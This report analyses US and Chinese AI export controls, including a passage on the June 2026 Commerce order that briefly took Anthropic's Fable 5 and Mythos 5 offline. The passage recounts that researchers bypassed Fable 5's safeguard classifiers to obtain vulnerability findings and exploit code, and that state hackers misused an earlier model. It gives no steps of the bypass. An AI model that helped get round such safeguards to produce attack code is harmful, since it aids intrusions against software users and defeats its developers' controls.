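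### The entry for weights, ECCN 4E091

The Diffusion Rule required a license to send a model's weights to any country if the developer had not published them and had used at least 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations) to train the model. That is about what 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can do in three months at 40% of their top speed. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not data collection.

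BIS believed that no existing model met this threshold, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. It wanted to control the next generation of models. It thought that controlling older models would achieve nothing, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones.

Published models were exempt at any size. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being, since small companies could build on them and independent researchers could test them for dangers. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without needing a license, provided the extra training was small. The rule's preamble set the limit at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or 25% of a figure tied to the best published model, whichever was higher. (Mondaq gives 10²⁵ and 10%, so a company near the line would have had to check the wording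 of the entry itself.)

The control also didn't apply to closed models weaker than the best published one, because nobody has much reason to steal a model when a better one is free. Officials would estimate how many training operations it took to match the best published model on widely used benchmarks, and a closed model trained with fewer operations needed no license.

For models above the threshold, the outcome depended on the buyer. BIS listed 18 close partners, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

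| Who receives the weights | Treatment under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|
| A French company in France | No license |
| A Japanese company's branch in Brazil | No license, if the branch met security conditions |
| An Indian or Pakistani ministry | License, with a presumption of denial |
| A Chinese company in China | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Anyone using the model only through an API | No new restriction |

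Neither India nor Pakistan was among the 18 partners, so the Diffusion Rule would have made it hard to sell copies of a leading model to either country. A vendor could still have offered both of them remote access.

BIS said it was this strict about copies because a terrorist group that obtained the weights even once might keep the model's full abilities permanently, and because weights are so easy to copy that a single leak could spread worldwide.

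The control also covered models that foreign companies trained abroad on American chips. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, American export law can apply to a product made abroad with American technology. BIS treated the chips as a major component of the plant that produced the weights. For example, a French developer that trained a model above the threshold in France, on Nvidia chips subject to American export law, would have needed a license from Washington to sell a copy to a ministry in Brazil. Officials would have reviewed its application with a presumption of denial.

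BIS also saw that a foreign company could rent American chips to train a model and then take the weights home. It told American cloud providers to treat it as a warning sign if a US subsidiary of a company from outside the 18 partners wanted to train a model above the threshold. A provider that ignored this sign might be helping to break the law.

### Is training compute a good measure of danger?

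BIS needed a test that exporters could apply before a sale, and training compute has practical advantages. Developers set a computing budget before they start training, so they know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. A count of operations is harder to dispute than a judgment about what a model can do. Research has found that, for a given model design, more training compute generally produces better performance. Training at this scale also takes thousands of advanced chips, whose export BIS already controlled. BIS called compute a reasonable proxy for performance and promised to consider better measures as they became available.

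Model designs improve, so a fixed threshold exempts more capable models every year. BIS itself noted that closed developers' private methods produced more capable models from the same amount of computing. Distillation, which trains a model on another model's outputs, causes a similar problem because it can produce a capable model with fairly little computing. The computing that went into the original model probably wouldn't have counted toward the new model's total, since the rule left out the collection of training data. The count also stops when training ends, although a model can often do better if its user uses more computing on each answer.

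Compute is also a better guide to general ability than to danger. BIS warned, for example, that a model trained on chemical or biological data could help non-experts make weapons. Such a specialized model could be dangerous even if it was trained with far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, while a model above that threshold would need a license even if it had no unusual skill in weapons or hacking.

The exemption for closed models weaker than the best published one would have corrected part of this, because the threshold for control would have risen as published models improved. If leading Chinese published models trail the American frontier by six to eight months, as the mid-2026 tests suggest, the control would have covered only models from roughly the last six to eight months. The exemption would also have let a Chinese developer loosen American export controls by publishing a stronger model.

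The threshold was a defensible way to choose which models to examine more closely. It was less suitable for a rule that presumed denial for most of the world, because an exporter whose model exceeded the threshold faced a likely refusal from the start, regardless of what the model could do.

### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Shortly before then, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, as Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) explains. Industry and allied governments had protested the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). ECCN 4E091 remained in the regulations for another 18 months but never blocked a sale.

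Older chip controls remained in force. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to send advanced chips to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the company itself is in another country. Some exporters evidently wondered whether BIS had suspended this requirement too. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, confirmed that it had not. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the requirement predated the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule didn't affect it.

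These controls made it hard for Chinese companies to buy the best American chips, but apparently not to rent them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips. Data centers there sold computing power to customers in China, and some of the chips were probably smuggled to China.

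BIS had addressed part of this trade in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) reports that BIS warned about supplying chips to cloud providers that train models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS called this a red flag for possible use in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A red flag obliges an exporter to investigate but doesn't forbid the sale.

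### The limit on rented chips

BIS (2026) announced a rule on November 15, 2026, to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip controls. It took effect on November 19 as an interim rule, so it is already binding, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads this unusual wording as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

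An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center abroad if it knows that the center provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing to restricted customers. BIS set that limit at 12 million "aggregate total processing performance", or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives

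990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s or newer H200s. Even at full speed, 750 H100s would need more than four years to perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, so the limit is well below what a company needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low because the Diffusion Rule would have let exporters ship more than twice as much computing power without a license under its small-order exception.

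BIS counts all of a data center's restricted customers together. If two Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s in the same building in Malaysia, the data center is over the limit. Separate sites also count as one if they are linked to share work. But a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected data centers. It could run many copies of a finished model on those chips, though training a single model across the sites would be difficult without linking them.

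BIS reviews license applications case by case, and the usual license exceptions don't apply. The rule exempts computing used only for recommendation systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users, if the exporter reports the arrangement. Systems that generate new content don't qualify.

### Restricted customers and countries

A restricted customer is any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or one of the 22 countries in Country Group D:5, which include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company doesn't need a military connection to be restricted, so a Chinese online retailer counts, as does its subsidiary in Singapore. The rule also covers computing that reaches such companies indirectly. If a Thai software firm rents chips to train a model for a client in Beijing, the computing counts as being for the client.

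Exporters therefore have to learn about their customers' customers. BIS expects them to obtain information about a data center's checks on its clients, including whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control those clients. Holland & Knight warns that if the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of a restricted use.

The duties continue after delivery. For example, a data center in Norway might serve only Norwegian firms for its first two years and then rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company. The rule requires the operator to get a license for that change, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. It does not exempt American operators of data centers abroad.

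Data centers already above the limit when BIS published the rule have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions".

A separate part of the rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and it can add others. Recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without this license, but it still needs a license if it plans to rent chips above the limit to Chinese companies. The law firm Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates among these countries, but a rule in the Federal Register has allowed the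 Emirati government and approved companies to receive advanced chips without a license since July 2026.

China itself can still buy some advanced chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for certain chips going to China and Macau, including Nvidia's H200, with case-by-case review. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and it requires the buyer to keep out unauthorized remote users. A Chinese company that wants to use 1,000 H200s therefore needs someone to get approval through case-by-case review, whether it imports the chips or rents them in Malaysia.

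### May BIS regulate a service?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items. When a company in Shanghai rents chips in Malaysia, the chips don't move, and BIS had long advised cloud providers that supplying computing power was not an export.

BIS tried to avoid this problem by attaching the license requirement to the hardware. An exporter can't ship chips to a data center if it knows that the center will rent too many of them to restricted customers. This resembles older end-use controls and is probably the easiest part of the rule for BIS to defend.

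The rule is more open to challenge when the chips are already abroad. A Malaysian operator that bought its chips legally years ago may now need American permission to take on a Chinese customer. BIS treats the new use as an in-country transfer, which has some basis because export law has long counted a change in an item's end use as a transfer. But according to WilmerHale, BIS appears to be claiming authority over a service that non-Americans provide. The firm also notes that the rule doesn't specify which prohibition a data center would violate by ignoring the 90-day deadline. The only stated consequence is that BIS may restrict later exports, perhaps because a direct penalty would be harder to justify.

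BIS also claims that some rentals have been illegal since 2023. Its chip controls from that year covered exports "for an entity" based in China. BIS now says this always included cases where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data center's computing power, and it urges companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster thinks BIS's claims about past deals can be contested, and National Law Review ridicules them as retroactive. In 2025, BIS called training for Chinese companies only a red flag, which is odd if these rentals had needed a license since 2023. But that warning covered a wider group of deals, so it doesn't settle the question.

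Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority over remote access. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access and penalize violations, as it does for exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from another location. The definition covers any controlled item, not only chips, so BIS could probably use the same authority to regulate API access to an AI model.

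The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors. U.S. Senate's *S. 3519* (2025) records that it went to the Banking Committee on December 17, 2025. In Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), the sponsors acknowledge that the 2018 act doesn't explicitly address remote access. In June 2026, FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) argued that the bill would close a dangerous loophole. The bill had not become law by November 18, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends on January 3, 2027.

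BIS's past support for the bill could count against the agency in court. Its case still looks fairly good for new shipments, but it is weak for rentals that took place before the rule. Few companies may want to challenge the agency, since most of those affected depend on it for their next license.

The bill would matter even if the courts upheld the whole rule. The new control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to cover a Virginia data center that rents American chips to a company in Shanghai.

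### Controlled chips, unlisted weights

As of early December 2026, BIS has published detailed rules for advanced chips and for renting them out abroad, but no classification for model weights. A vendor needs a license to send a large shipment of H100s to most customers in Malaysia, but under the ordinary rules it can send them the weights of its best model without one. The controls on particular users and uses still apply to weights, and BIS can write to individual developers, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

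There are reasons to treat chips and weights differently. Few companies can make advanced chips, and customs officers can inspect shipments of them, while weights are only a file. Anyone who obtains the weights still needs chips to use them. The government also wants American models to spread abroad, and a worldwide license requirement for weights would slow that.

But running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte each, which equals the combined memory of 35 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. In practice a copy needs somewhat more, because the chips also have to store intermediate results. A Chinese company that obtained the weights of an American model of that size could still run close to 20 copies on rented chips without exceeding the limit.

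## What happened when the United States put Anthropic's models under export control?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department had no working rule for AI models, because it had decided not to enforce its export control on model weights. Instead, it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license before the company gave any foreigner access to its two newest models. Anthropic responded by switching both off for every customer worldwide. Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later. This is the first known case of a commercial AI model going offline because of American export law.

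### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on Tuesday, June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. Fable 5, the public version, had much stronger safeguards. The most important were classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

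Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

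Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). This was an is-informed letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company without a published rule. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes it as covering exports "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

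Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because an Indian student in Boston is a foreign person under export law and an American tourist in Delhi is not. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order also covered the company's own foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. (Two lawyers from the firm wrote the piece after representing a customer that sued over the order.) That evening, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including American customers to whom the order did not legally apply, and left its older models running.

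### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at Commerce the following Monday. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic admits that the new classifier also blocks more harmless programming and debugging requests than the old one.

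Lutnick partly relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex and to their foreign employees without a license. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use it again. The letter didn't change the restrictions on Fable 5, so for four days some customers could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while none could use Fable 5. Commerce knew who the Mythos users were, which helps explain the difference.

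The third letter, on June 30, ended the controls. A license was "no longer required" for "the Mythos or Fable models" (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to restore the requirement if Anthropic broke these promises or if circumstances changed.

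| Period in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 to 12 | The public | A few Glasswing partners |
| June 12 to 26 | No customers | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | No customers | Approved US organizations, as Anthropic restored their accounts |
| From July 1 | The public, worldwide | Approved US organizations, with wider access still under discussion |

The June 30 letter clearly ended the license requirement for both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but press accounts disagree about whether Mythos 5 remained under export control. S&P Global (2026) wrote in mid-July that the government had only "partially reversed" the restriction, and NDTV's *US Lifts Export Ban On Anthropic's Fable 5* described the future of foreign Mythos users as undefined. Access to Mythos 5 remained limited because Anthropic had never offered it to the public and was still consulting the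 government about which Glasswing partners should get it back. Foreign partners therefore still had no access in early July, even though the legal ban had ended.

Those consultations were part of a larger set of promises. Anthropic said it would give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, assign staff to help with testing, and set aside computing power for government research. It also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would be based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If regulators had agreed on such a scale before June, Anthropic and Commerce could at least have argued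 from the same criteria.

### Did Commerce have the authority?

The letter relied on two legal provisions, which the law firm Mayer Brown examined in its note on Mondaq. One is section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS send notices under the rule on military-intelligence users.

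The 2018 act mentions informing a person of a license requirement as one way to impose an interim control, so Congress expected letters of this kind. But the act also describes how the government should first identify an emerging technology, with several agencies involved and a chance for the public to comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

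Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House hearing in July that no interagency review had taken place, S&P Global reports. He said none was necessary because is-informed letters, unlike license applications, don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That explanation fits the military-intelligence rule fairly well, since the rule lets BIS act by notice. It doesn't explain how Commerce could treat the two models as an emerging technology under the 2018 act without following the process the act describes.

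The military-intelligence rule has a different problem, because it concerns named countries while Lutnick's order covered the whole world. The government's best answer is that the rule also covers diversion, in which an item reaches a forbidden user through someone else. Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, so an order limited to those countries would have changed almost nothing. A Chinese intelligence officer would more likely use an account opened by a company in Canada or a contact in Britain. When anyone can reach a service over the internet, a customer's stated country is weak evidence of who is using it.

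That argument could justify restrictions on many customers outside China and Russia, but it is hard to apply to all of them. The rule allows notices about "specific" exports that pose an unacceptable risk. If every foreign hospital and every British civil servant counts as a possible front for Chinese intelligence, the rule's list of countries no longer limits anything. The order applied equally to India and Pakistan, neither of which is on that list. Mondaq calls it "without precedent" to use these grounds to require a license for every foreign person, but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign intelligence a factual basis.

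It is also doubtful whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had told cloud companies for years that letting customers run software on a remote server is not an export. The letter's legal basis is weakest for an ordinary customer in Paris who sends a question and gets an answer, and probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, who might see the weights or source code. Showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague is the classic example of a deemed export.

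Commerce could argue that some answers are themselves exports, such as code that exploits a vulnerability. Along these lines, Mayer Brown suggests reading Lutnick's letter narrowly, as an attempt by BIS to control the models' offensive output rather than a claim of power over AI models in general. But the letter covered all requests, even one for a cake recipe, when a requirement limited to hacking-related output would have been enough for that purpose.

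The legal case looks plausible for a brief emergency measure aimed at customers who might be fronts for hostile intelligence services, but much weaker for a lasting, worldwide ban on using a model through a website.

### Letters instead of rules

Before 2026, Commerce had used is-informed letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters often came before broader public rules. They are useful in an emergency because BIS can send one in a day and, since they are private, they don't reveal to hackers which weakness the government is worried about.

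The disadvantage of a private letter is that other companies can't learn much from it. A chip designer whose competitor gets one can compare the speeds of their products to judge whether it might get one too. An AI developer in the summer of 2026 couldn't tell whether its own model would lead to a letter, because Commerce had published neither a capability threshold nor a standard for safeguards. The House members asked whether other models had the same abilities and whether the government had evaluated them all the same way.

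The order was also hard to reconcile with President Trump's executive order of June 2, which set up a voluntary system for developers to share new models with the government up to 30 days before release. Spencer Fane notes that the executive order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", yet Commerce demanded a license ten days after it was issued. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that after lifting the controls, Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The system is hard to call voluntary if a model needs this kind of approval from a cabinet secretary before it can return to the market.

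Kessler's answers at the July hearing suggested that BIS, for now, prefers the threat of another letter to a published rule. When a Democratic member asked how the government could get the next company to cooperate voluntarily, Kessler said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. When a Republican asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies, he said he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

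### How dangerous was the flaw?

Anthropic's main defense was that Amazon's researchers had found very little. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane. The shutdown also took a tool away from the many defenders who use these models to find flaws before attackers do.

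Anthropic added that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind, and that recalling a model for each one would stop nearly all new releases. The company's tests are not neutral evidence, since it was trying to get its product back. But outsiders can repeat them, because most of the comparison models were on sale and anyone could download Kimi.

The government's case rests on the broader risk rather than the particular flaws that Amazon's researchers found. Officials knew that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, that its maker considered it an exceptional hacking tool, and that somebody had bypassed a safeguard within three days of its release. They couldn't know how much further a foreign intelligence service might get with the same idea, and Chinese state-sponsored hackers had already misused an earlier Claude model in 2025. Unlike a two-week loss of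 service, data theft can't be undone. Given what officials knew that Friday, a short pause was a defensible precaution, even if later tests showed that this particular bypass gave attackers nothing new.

Kessler told the House that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said that such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, the center tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it is unclear why Commerce acted when its own experts thought well of the old safeguards, though even very strong safeguards might not be enough for a sufficiently dangerous model.

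The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. According to Axios, the administration says Anthropic failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem and that the letter contained no details. If officials had warned the company and got a dismissive answer, the sudden order would be easier to justify. The House members asked Lutnick for the dates of the first contact and whether anyone had invited Anthropic to fix the problem voluntarily. Those dates would help settle this dispute more than arguments about export law would.

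### Was Anthropic singled out?

Many observers suspected a political motive, because Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the administration. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to let it use their models "for any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused to sign without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models.

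In early March the Pentagon went further and declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. The designation required the armed forces to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defense contractors from using them in government work (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Anthropic challenged the designation in federal court. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had publicly accused the company of being "woke" and of using fear to obtain regulations that suited it. Trump had called its people "Leftwing nut jobs".

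The strongest evidence of unequal treatment is that Commerce required no license for weaker models that could do what Fable 5 had done. Spencer Fane also notes that Lutnick addressed the June 30 letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, rather than to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, whom the administration had attacked. That may show some personal hostility, but it is weak evidence of why Commerce acted in the first place.

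There is also good evidence that the security concern was real. The warning came from Amazon, which had no obvious reason to want Anthropic punished. Commerce lifted the order after Anthropic improved its safeguards, although the Pentagon dispute remained unresolved. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that officials also asked OpenAI, which had better relations with the White House, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. OpenAI announced this on June 26, the same day Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5.

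The comparison with OpenAI is imperfect because OpenAI received a request before a release, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties after hundreds of millions of people had access. The request also became public two weeks after the Anthropic letter, when the administration had an interest in looking consistent. Dean Ball, a former Trump official who had become a critic, said he couldn't tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or an extreme form of concern for national security. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product "as a munition in every press release".

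Both motives probably played a part. Real concern about hacking explains why officials wanted to restrict the model, and the quarrel with Anthropic may help explain why they started with an order instead of a telephone call. No published document proves that the quarrel influenced that choice.

### The lawsuit and what came after

Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the government in a Washington federal court on June 23. It asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act, and said it would seek an injunction to block the order's enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The case would have been hard to win because the act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for challenging a federal agency. Legion would probably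 have had to show that Commerce had clearly exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

The court never ruled on the question because Legion voluntarily dropped its claims soon after access returned, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. She was speaking for her client, but she is right that the withdrawal left the legal question open. If Commerce sends a similar letter and withdraws it within weeks, the next lawsuit may also end without a ruling.

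Commerce has published no rule for models since then. Its November 2026 rule covers chips and servers and removed the old control on model weights, as Holland & Knight explain. No second letter restricting a model had become public by early December, though is-informed letters are private and a company may have reasons not to disclose one. Anthropic therefore operates under promises to the government whose exact terms are not public, and Commerce could impose another license requirement if it decides that Anthropic has broken them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the settlement as a fragile truce.

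### What allies learned

American allies lost access at the same time as everyone else. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but the order barred the institute's British staff, like all other foreigners, from using the model. Axios wrote that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities. In early July, the European Commission and other foreign users of Mythos 5 still didn't know whether they would get it back.

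The G7 summit opened in France a few days after the shutdown, and Lutnick traveled there with Trump. President Macron warned at the summit that a supplier's government can cut off access overnight. His warning applied whether or not Washington had been right about Fable 5, because even an ally that fully accepted the security argument would still have lost the model without notice, a hearing or a way to appeal.

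Many people conclude from this that Washington's power to revoke access will push other countries to build their own AI or adopt downloadable Chinese models, which Washington cannot switch off. Anthropic's own tests provided some evidence for this view, showing that Kimi K2.7 could do everything that had alarmed the government about Fable 5.

Ball also criticized the administration's priorities, noting that it was willing to sell advanced chips to China but had barred the British from using America's best models. This was an odd way to divide the benefits if the purpose was to keep the United States ahead of China. Kahn also reports that Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, predicted that Chinese-born researchers at American AI companies would go home after learning that their employer might suddenly have to lock them out of their own work.

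But American models are hard to replace. Most countries can't afford to train a leading model, and those that try would probably still need American chips. Using a Chinese open-weight model is much cheaper, but it carries its own security and political risks. So countries will most likely keep using American models for most work and hold a downloaded model in reserve. Spencer Fane similarly suggests that companies ask suppliers to prove they can switch to another model if the government pulls the first.

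Revocable access also has some advantages for allies. If Washington could never withdraw a model with serious hacking abilities, it might not let foreigners use it at all. A copy of the weights would protect the French army against a sudden cutoff, but if someone stole that copy, neither Paris nor Washington could take it back. The problem in June was that allies had accepted revocable access without any agreement about when Washington would withdraw it. A treaty, or even a published promise to give allied governments notice, would address part of Macron's complaint without giving anyone the weights.

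The US government has not decided which risk worries it more. Marc Andreessen, an investor who advises the White House, said on his company's podcast that one group in Washington wants American AI to spread as widely as possible so that China doesn't set the rules, while another wants to hold back the most powerful models. He favors the first group, but NDTV reports that he admitted it was losing. The American AI Exports Program, which was taking applications from companies until the end of June, follows the first group's approach. A foreign health ministry could therefore have been invited to build on American AI and lost access to the best American model in the same month.

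## How do China, Europe and the multilateral regimes control AI exports?

On October 16, 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed a license requirement for exporting the core technology of the country's most advanced AI models. The draft list in their Announcement No. 48 is not yet binding, but the announcement also imposed a duty to register exports, which took effect the same day. Five weeks later, the United States repealed its own unenforced control on model weights.

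### The draft and the duty already in force

China's Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export bans some technologies from leaving the country and requires a license for others. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that the catalogue is based on the Foreign Trade Law and is separate from China's dual-use controls. *AI 企业出海（三）* (刘, 蒋 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun for AI companies going abroad, describes the two systems as parallel and only partly overlapping. A Chinese vendor therefore has to check both.

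The draft would add 40 technologies to the Catalogue, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of six of the AI technologies and require licenses for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N. The ministries took comments until November 15, and the list does not seem to have become final since. JT&N still called it a draft on November 17, as did the Korean firm Yulchon in *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), which was posted on December 1 but may have been written somewhat earlier.

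The registration duty will last until the final list takes effect. Exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a technology on the draft list to someone abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign entity gain ownership or control of technology in China. The Commerce Ministry can add other cases by notice. Exporters must also register deals already under way on October 16. They state who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what expected price, as etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026) reports.

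A company that has registered can apparently go ahead without a license, even with a technology that the draft would ban, unless the existing Catalogue or another law stops it. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, found no earlier revision of the Catalogue that came with a registration requirement, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license.

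### Which models would need a license?

The draft would restrict the core technology of any large model that meets one of three tests. Core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), the source code, the architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient. A developer could therefore need a license to share training code with a foreign partner even if it did not export the finished model.

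A model meets the first test if its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same threshold as in the repealed American control. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached this level by October 20. The largest Chinese training runs had used about a fifth as much computing.

The second test is whether a model has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 are that large: Moonshot's Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B. DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Meituan and Z.ai have none yet, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to reach that size.

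Models can pass the second test without coming close to the first because many Chinese developers use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the model works on each token (a word or piece of a word). The name of Alibaba's last model indicates 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active at a time. By a common estimate, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, so this model would reach the first threshold only after

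10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 95 × 10⁹) ≈ 175 trillion tokens.

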